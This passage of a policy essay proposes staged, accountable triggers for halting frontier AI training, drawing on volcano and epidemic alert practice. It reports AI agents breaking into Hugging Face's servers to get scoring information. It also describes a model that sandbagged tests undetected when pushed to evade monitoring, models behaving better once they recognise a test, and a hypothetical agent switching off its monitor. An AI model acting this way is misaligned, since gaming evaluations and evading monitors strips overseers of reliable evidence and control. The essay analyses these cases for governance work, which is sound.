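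METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI speeds up its own development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So almost four months later, experts with extensive private data still could not say for certain whether a company had passed its own alert level. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. There may have been good reasons, as there were at Mammoth Lakes, but outsiders find it hard to follow an alert level when the body that applies it can also redefine it.

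### How AI signals differ from natural ones

The scientists at Pinatubo had no record of that volcano's behaviour, but they could compare it with other volcanoes. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is nothing to compare the 2026 incidents with, and the years without one are weak evidence about the risk. If developers had released 30 frontier models (an invented figure), each with a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 55 percent chance that none of them did. A record without catastrophes is therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would accept from a power station, and it covers only models weaker than the next one.

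Estimates of AI risk have to rely on expert opinion because there is no record of how often disasters occur. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 10 percent, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can check whether these experts are well calibrated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of smaller incidents across the industry and wants companies to log them systematically. Such a log would begin to fill the gap if companies also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Without such a record, officials should look for measures that make sense whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, but the gap is not a reason to act earlier or later.

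AI developers control the hazard and also hold most of the evidence about it, whereas the company that owned Whakaari did not run the seismometers there. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish its detailed account, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside researchers' report. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence of safety, while bad news that does emerge deserves a quick response, because the company had reasons to hold it back. Some critics suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to attract rules that hurt competitors. Either suspicion is a reason to let outsiders see the evidence itself.

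An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a volcano behaves the same whether or not it is monitored. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time, and dangerous models pass it 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass, a pass lowers the probability only to about 6 percent.

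Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. In a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack, an older OpenAI model went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

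Bad test results are still mostly reliable evidence about a model, but good ones are less so. This is a reason to act earlier, because a passed test is a weak reason to delay a precaution. But if regulators ignored good results entirely, no developer could ever show that a model was safe, and a halt could never end. Regulators would also need other evidence, such as inspections of how a company trains its models.

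Unlike an evacuation, a halt would stop the dangerous process itself, so it could in principle prevent the whole loss. This lowers the action threshold and so favours acting earlier. A halt also has to come before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues argue that after that point governments would have to control the model's use as well as the training of new ones, which takes far more intrusive measures.

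Volcanic unrest usually fades by itself, but AI training would be as risky after a halt as before it unless somebody had used the time to make it safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or cyberattacks from the weak models of the time. By this reasoning, a halt that comes too early uses up time that safety researchers could use better later. He considers today's models an almost endless source of such lessons, so on his account this reason for waiting no longer applies. Those models would also remain available for study during a training halt.

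No town gains when its neighbour evacuates, but a company or country that stops training alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, pointing to what could happen if one developer paused and others did not. A lone halt prevents less harm because the risk from other developers remains, and it could add to the danger if the new leader were less careful. These are reasons to avoid a long halt by one party and to negotiate an agreement before any signal appears, but not to delay a halt that all the rivals observe together.

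### Should governments wait for a signal?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt first. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and inspects how their owners use them. The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, without exceeding the treaty's limit. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems.

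The treaty's proponents oppose waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. Delay would also make a halt harder to enforce, because chips would spread and governments might build secret facilities. The proponents concede that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, burdening industry, giving up the American lead and creating powers that governments could abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

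The argument from unpredictability works well against a plan to stop at the last safe moment. It cannot by itself show that training should stop now, since people could have made the same argument ten years ago. To argue for stopping now, Scher and colleagues rely on the 10 percent estimate and on their judgement that developers may be only a few years from superhuman AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the pause as a first step that would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This partly addresses the problem of rivals, because a short pause uses up only part of a lead, but it is uncertain whether China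 would respond as hoped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. But he wants slower progress because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

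At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so he was not waiting for another signal. But the effect may be small. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay puts off dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

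These three positions differ mainly over how long safety work will take, and less over how to read the incidents of 2026. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is short enough for American companies to slow down and perhaps stay ahead. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and Scher and colleagues think it could take decades. No country has a lead that long, so both positions depend on an international agreement. Evidence about how quickly researchers are solving safety problems would bear on this question more directly than another incident, which would not settle it.

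The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing progress. They do not say when anyone should use them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signatory warned that a bad implementation "can make things worse". In Guadeloupe, the useful question about a scientific quarrel was whether it affected the decision. The disagreement over when to halt AI training does not affect the decision to build tools for verifying a halt, because Scher and colleagues need them immediately and anyone who prefers to wait for a signal would need them later.

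Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt two further assumptions behind waiting: that a signal will come and that governments will understand it. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. A disaster would more probably come from a weaker system, and companies could then argue for better AI as the remedy, for example as a defence against terrorists who use AI to start epidemics. Small incidents could also become so familiar that nobody reacts to a slightly bigger one. They point out that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory accident was one possible origin.

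The events of 2026 count partly against them. OpenAI held back its largest training run, and the head of a rival company cited the attack as a reason to slow the whole industry. But OpenAI's run resumed within weeks, and no government imposed a halt. The argument about missing warnings is also weaker than it may seem. If a dangerous AI would give no warning, a quiet year should neither reassure nor alarm anyone, so the case that the danger is high needs other support.

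Halting on weak evidence can harm people by delaying cures, although they may never know it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to bring many such cures sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would save a million lives a year. Since there are about 8 billion people, a one-year halt would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If that probability is 10 percent, the halt would only need to remove more than 1/800 of the risk.

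This explains why people who accept the 10 percent estimate regard the losses from a halt as small. But this reasoning supports a halt only if it would lower the risk. If a halt passed the lead to a more reckless developer, the same stakes would count against it. With so many lives at stake, even a speculative danger can appear to justify a halt, so governments should ask for evidence that the danger is real and that a halt would work.

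A needless halt could also damage governments' credibility. The research on tornado warnings suggests that people forgive many small false alarms, but it offers little evidence about how they would react to a single huge one. Companies that had lost a year of work, and patients who had waited longer for a treatment, would have good reason to oppose a second halt.

### Which lessons carry over

Staged responses carry over best, because stopping one test disrupts far less work than stopping the world's training. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The cost-loss rule supports pausing even if most such alerts are false. A similar pause requirement would probably have stopped the test on 27 June.

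The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers the next day. Because agents can act this quickly, containing them resembles earthquake early warning, where engineers choose the threshold in advance and machines apply it. A large training run, however, lasts for months, so people have time to debate whether to halt it, as officials do when a volcano shows signs of unrest.

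The volcanic ash in Guadeloupe showed the value of a second laboratory, and that lesson also applies to AI training. Early reports said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts and found that most were after information about the scoring. The correction affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. However, these researchers depended on OpenAI's invitation, while outside scientists in 1976 could examine the ash for themselves.

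South Africa's experience with Omicron applies even more strongly to AI. If a halt applied only to the company or country that reported an alarming result, others would learn to look less carefully or say less. A halt that covered every comparable developer would remove much of that incentive. Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but it will be of little use if each side expects the other to exploit what it hears.

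Fixed expiry dates suit earthquake advisories better than halts to AI training. Japan can end an earthquake advisory after a week because the danger declines at a known rate. A training halt that expired on a set date might end with the danger unchanged, so reviewers should assess what safety researchers have achieved during the halt. But a halt with no end date could continue out of habit.

Learning from a record of hits and false alarms hardly carries over to halting AI training. After an evacuation, the volcano erupts or it doesn't, and forecasters can compare the result with their estimate. If a halt works, no catastrophe follows, which is also what people would see if there had never been any danger. Neither officials nor their critics could therefore use the outcome to judge the halt. Both would have to argue from the reasons officials published at the start and the findings officials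 had said would change their minds.

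## Designing staged and accountable triggers for an AI training halt

Governments that have not written down their reasons and conditions for a halt before a crisis will have to invent them during it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and found that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. It advises governments to keep finished drafts ready. It recounts that American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, years before states adopted one at Kigali in 2016.

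The nearest thing to such a draft for AI in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers sets a condition for stopping training, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

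A procedure for halting training would need more than this, starting with an agreement among the main AI-developing states that covers training runs above a set amount of compute. Such an agreement could contain the steps below.

### Name the signals

The agreement should list the signals in advance, because companies and governments will have reasons to argue about them later. The list should include dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and disobedient behaviour, such as switching off monitoring software. It should also include failures of oversight, such as outside testers getting a harmful program past a company's monitors, because these make the company's reports of no trouble less reliable.

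China has a partial example of staged triggers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

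Many Western companies have similar thresholds in their frontier safety policies, which state which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Eight others had promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published it. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because no fixed threshold forces a decision.

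Japan's earthquake advisories show the value of a trigger that experts can measure within hours. But the trigger must also track the severity of the harm, which the influenza phases of 2009 did not. Few AI signals meet both requirements. Compute, for example, is easy to measure but only a rough proxy for danger, and nobody can directly measure a model's intentions, which matter greatly.

Any fixed list will also miss something. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which existing policies don't explicitly address. Developers may also train models to pass the listed tests. The list should therefore end with an open question like those in the International Health Regulations, such as whether an event is both serious and unexpected. An open question will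 bring in more false reports, but they do little harm if a report leads only to closer monitoring.

Companies would also need a reporting deadline. Zhang and colleagues compare three existing ones. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A model that switches off its monitor during a test may cause no injury or disruption, so a deadline that depends on such harm would not cover it. The agreement could instead require a report within 24 hours of staff noticing a listed signal, even if no one has been harmed.

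### Set the evidence for each stage

The 1976 memo on swine flu vaccination offered only "go or no go". Staged triggers give officials more choices, and each stage can have its own standard of evidence.

| Stage | Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer watch | The developer preserves all records and reports weekly to inspectors | One listed signal without an established harmless cause | Nobody: it starts automatically | 30 days |
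| 2. Outside inspection | Inspectors read the records, question staff and repeat the tests | The developer cannot rule out a real danger within 72 hours | Head of the national AI safety institute | 60 days |
| 3. Short hold on larger runs | All developers with comparable models pause their largest runs; smaller research continues | An outside team has reproduced the signal, or two signals have separate causes | Head of the agreement's international agency | 30 days, renewable once |
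| 4. Full halt | All member states stop training above the compute ceiling | Teams from at least two states have confirmed a danger that goes beyond one developer and that a hold cannot contain | Council of member states | Six months, then a new vote |

The first two stages take effect if nobody can rule out the danger. Scientists at Pinatubo used the same standard, and so did Anthropic in May 2025. It strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. The two higher stages require an outside team to confirm the evidence, to avoid mistakes like the report of fresh glass in Guadeloupe.

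Confirming a warning sign takes time, and a danger may pass through every alert stage within days, as it did at Pinatubo. Officials must be able to skip stages and order a hold if the evidence is already good enough. They should also keep the first stage confidential. States dropped WHO's proposed lower alert tier partly because they feared how others would react, and a company will report less readily if each report attracts news coverage.

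### A worked example

Suppose experts estimate a 1 percent chance that a new generation of models will cause a catastrophe within a year, with a loss of 1,000 units. All figures here are invented. Each stage costs more than the one below it and averts more of the loss. A stage's action threshold is the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted.

| Stage | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Action threshold | Share of false alarms at the threshold |
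|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watch | 1 | 50 | 2 percent | 98 percent |
| Outside inspection | 5 | 100 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| Short hold | 30 | 300 | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Full halt | 100 | 400 | 25 percent | 75 percent |

The probabilities cover a year, although a hold lasts only a month, because a fault that developers repair during the hold stays repaired. A measure counts as a false alarm here if no catastrophe would have happened without it. Officials could not directly observe whether one would have happened, so the last column shows what to expect if the probabilities are right.

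Suppose an agent then switches off the software that monitors it, and that this would happen with 60 percent of dangerous generations of models and 6 percent of safe ones. That likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of a catastrophe from 1 percent to about 9 percent. This justifies an outside inspection, even though about 91 percent of inspections ordered at that probability would be false alarms.

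The inspectors find a second signal. The model scores much worse on hacking tests that look official than on ones that look like ordinary work, which suggests it may be hiding its ability. If this gap is five times as common among dangerous generations as among safe ones, the odds of danger become 50 to 99, a probability of 34 percent, which is enough for a full halt. But the inspectors also discover that unstable test software can both disconnect the monitor and lower the scores, so the two signals may share a harmless cause. If the inspectors therefore reduce the second ratio from 5 to 2, the odds are 20 to 99 and the probability is 17 percent, which triggers a short hold. About 83 percent of holds at that probability would be false alarms.

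The result also depends heavily on how often safe models switch off monitors. If they do so in 20 percent of cases instead of 6 percent, the final probability falls below 6 percent, which justifies only an inspection. Nobody has measured this rate, so the panel should publish a range of probabilities until companies also log their uneventful test runs.

A harder objection is that a loss of 1,000 units is far too small if the feared event is human extinction. The loss would then be so large that every threshold would fall close to zero, and the 1 percent starting estimate would justify a full halt before any signal appeared. Scher and colleagues would halt without waiting for one. The ladder is for governments that do not trust such estimates enough to act on them alone, or that doubt a halt based on so little evidence would last. People who want a halt now could still support the ladder as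 second best, because the halt they prefer would also need its inspections and compute ceiling.

### Separate the finding from the decision

To prevent a repeat of L'Aquila, a technical panel should sign its finding, with a probability and any dissents, before officials comment on it. Officials would then decide what to do and explain any departure from the published thresholds.

Chatham House suggests giving national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, a formal role in crises. The institutes already carry out joint tests and have access agreements with leading developers. They are new, but so was Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when WannaCry disrupted hospitals in 2017, and its technical credibility let it coordinate the response. However, an institute's government may want its own companies to lead in AI, so scientists from the developer's home state should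 never form a majority of the panel.

The officials who decide on a halt will need legal powers. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, and that let governments demand data and temporarily restrict operations. Courts should be able to review how these powers are used. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

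- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast abilities grow.

The third is closest to the ladder, because approval before release comes too late to stop a dangerous training run. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

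China has more of the general emergency procedures in place. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines for generative AI define four levels of severity. In early 2026, regulators moved quickly to restrict an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and recommend requiring every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risk and have a frontier safety policy.

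Companies should also say beforehand what they will do. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and public agencies file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, how they would act, and what resources they would use. A company could post a bond that it loses if it fails to follow its plan. In experiments on climate cooperation that Mengesha cites, players who wanted to cooperate stopped investing enough when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was. Published plans would reduce a similar uncertainty among AI companies about what their rivals will do. Companies have reasons to resist, since a vague policy leaves them more freedom and a badly set trigger damages their credibility.

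### Choose between acting first and asking first

The rules could let the head of the international agency order a training hold at once and have a committee confirm it within five days, or they could require the head to consult the committee first. WHO took the first approach for Ebola in May 2026, which saved time but made it awkward for the committee to disagree. Consulting the committee first gives the decision more authority but allows delay, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

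The example can show when to start a hold before the committee decides. A 30-day hold causes a loss of 30 units, or about 7 a week, and averts a loss of 300 if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the 17 percent risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of catastrophe in the next week is only about 0.3 percent, so starting the hold a week earlier averts an expected loss of about 1 unit. Waiting for the committee is then the better choice. Acting first is better if the chance of catastrophe in that week is above about 2.3 percent, which is 7 divided by 300. The chance could be that high if agents are already breaking into outside systems, as they did at Hugging Face.

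A reasonable rule would therefore let the agency's head order a hold before the committee meets only when the panel finds that the danger could grow within days. The hold would lapse after five days unless the committee confirmed it. In all other cases the agency's head would wait for the committee, which would have to meet within 72 hours of the panel's finding. If it did not, the agency's head could act alone. Member states should choose the committee's members in advance, to avoid a delay like the one over Guadeloupe in 1976. A full halt should always require the committee's advice and a vote of the council, because it would stop work in countries where no signal has appeared.

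### Limit vetoes and plan for outsiders

Under the International Health Regulations, the affected state must be heard but cannot block an emergency declaration. The United States and China are unlikely to accept the same rule for a full halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A workable compromise would let neither country veto inspections or holds of up to 60 days, but would require both to agree to a full halt.

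This compromise is weakest when the danger comes from a leading American or Chinese developer, because its government could block the full halt. The panel would still publish its finding, which would at least make refusing harder. Some researchers propose a technical alternative in which each member state holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. This would prevent any state from vetoing a halt, but it would also let states sabotage their rivals.

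In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts considered such steps important (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the AI agreement that Bessent reported was that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The channel could carry the first reports of a listed signal, but without a shared definition, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

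States outside the agreement could use a long halt to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines one that acquires enough chips to match the members' largest permitted runs and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a state that began building on the first day of a 60-day hold could not finish before the hold ended. Outsiders would therefore gain little from a hold unless they already had the capacity. A six-month halt would give them enough time, and the council should not order one without controls on chip exports to states that refuse to join.

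No international body currently has the authority to order a hold or a halt. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so most of that work will fall to a successor.

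### Publish the reasons, even when some evidence is secret

An AI agency should publish its reasons for every decision to inspect or take a stronger measure, giving the signal, the estimated probability, the dissents, the threshold, and the findings that would end the measure. WHO's May 2026 statement on Ebola is a useful example. Such openness would be harder for an AI agency, because a full account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack, and test records may contain trade secrets.

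The panel could put such details in a sealed annex. Inspectors from at least two rival states would read it and state publicly whether it supports the finding. Officials should not order a hold or a halt on evidence that only the accusing state has seen, because competitors would suspect a trick to slow them down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation between the United States and China might begin with non-sensitive technical information. But some evidence will be too sensitive to show any rival. A government that holds it could still stop its own developers, but could not use it to stop developers elsewhere.

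### Protect the people who report

Inspectors depend on engineers who tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the dismissals were communicated had chilled open disagreement about safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

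Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers sent. Both could be partly right, since a company can enforce a sound confidentiality rule in a way that frightens other staff. The agreement could reduce such disputes by naming inspectors to whom employees may send any record related to a listed signal through a secure channel. An independent reviewer would have to approve any dismissal connected with such a report. Companies could still punish staff who gave the same records to competitors or left them unprotected.

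An outside evaluator chosen and paid by a developer may hesitate to deliver a finding that stops a training run, so the international agency should assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. Panel members should not be punished for honest estimates that turn out to be wrong, but this protection should not cover knowingly false statements. They should also have a duty to correct officials who misstate their findings, which the experts at L'Aquila did not do.

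The EU code does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues also recommend blameless reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. Both measures make honest reports more likely, but a developer that repeatedly ignores its own alarms should still face a penalty.

Company leaders face a legal risk when they support a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal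 agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers' general concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to produce less can raise prices and keep out new competitors. This is another reason for a public authority to order the hold. Companies would then be following the law, and the authority could check that the hold lasts no longer than safety requires. Until a law exists, regulators could publish guidance on which safety information competitors may exchange.

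### Fix the conditions for resuming

Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly cover how a single state may leave. He also compared possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it does not show whether the danger has passed, and developers could spend the last months preparing for larger runs. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide but harder to verify. A period without incidents is only weak evidence that less restricted development would be safe, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

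Even a demanding test can miss weaknesses in an AI system. In work that Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The conditions for resuming training should therefore include an open challenge as well as tests by a chosen team.

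Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement as a whole, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for another two years or let them end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Withdrawal clauses can lead to disputes, and many members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

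The conditions for lifting a hold or a halt should be narrower and tied to the signals that caused it. A developer should be able to resume training once inspectors have found the cause, the developer has fixed it, and an outside team has repeated the original test without seeing the problem. A hold would end on its fixed date unless the committee renewed it and gave new reasons. A halt would end after six months unless the council voted to renew it, but the panel would first have to publish whether the conditions for lifting it had been met, so the public would know if the council let training resume too early.

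In the invented example, the inspectors repair the test software during the hold and repeat the first test, and this time the agent does not interfere with its monitor. Suppose 90 percent of safe generations of models would pass the repeated test, as would 30 percent of dangerous ones, because some models recognise tests. The pass then divides the odds of danger by three, from 20:99 to about 7:99, which is a probability of 6 percent. This is below the threshold for a hold but above the threshold for an inspection, so the large runs would resume while the inspectors stayed.
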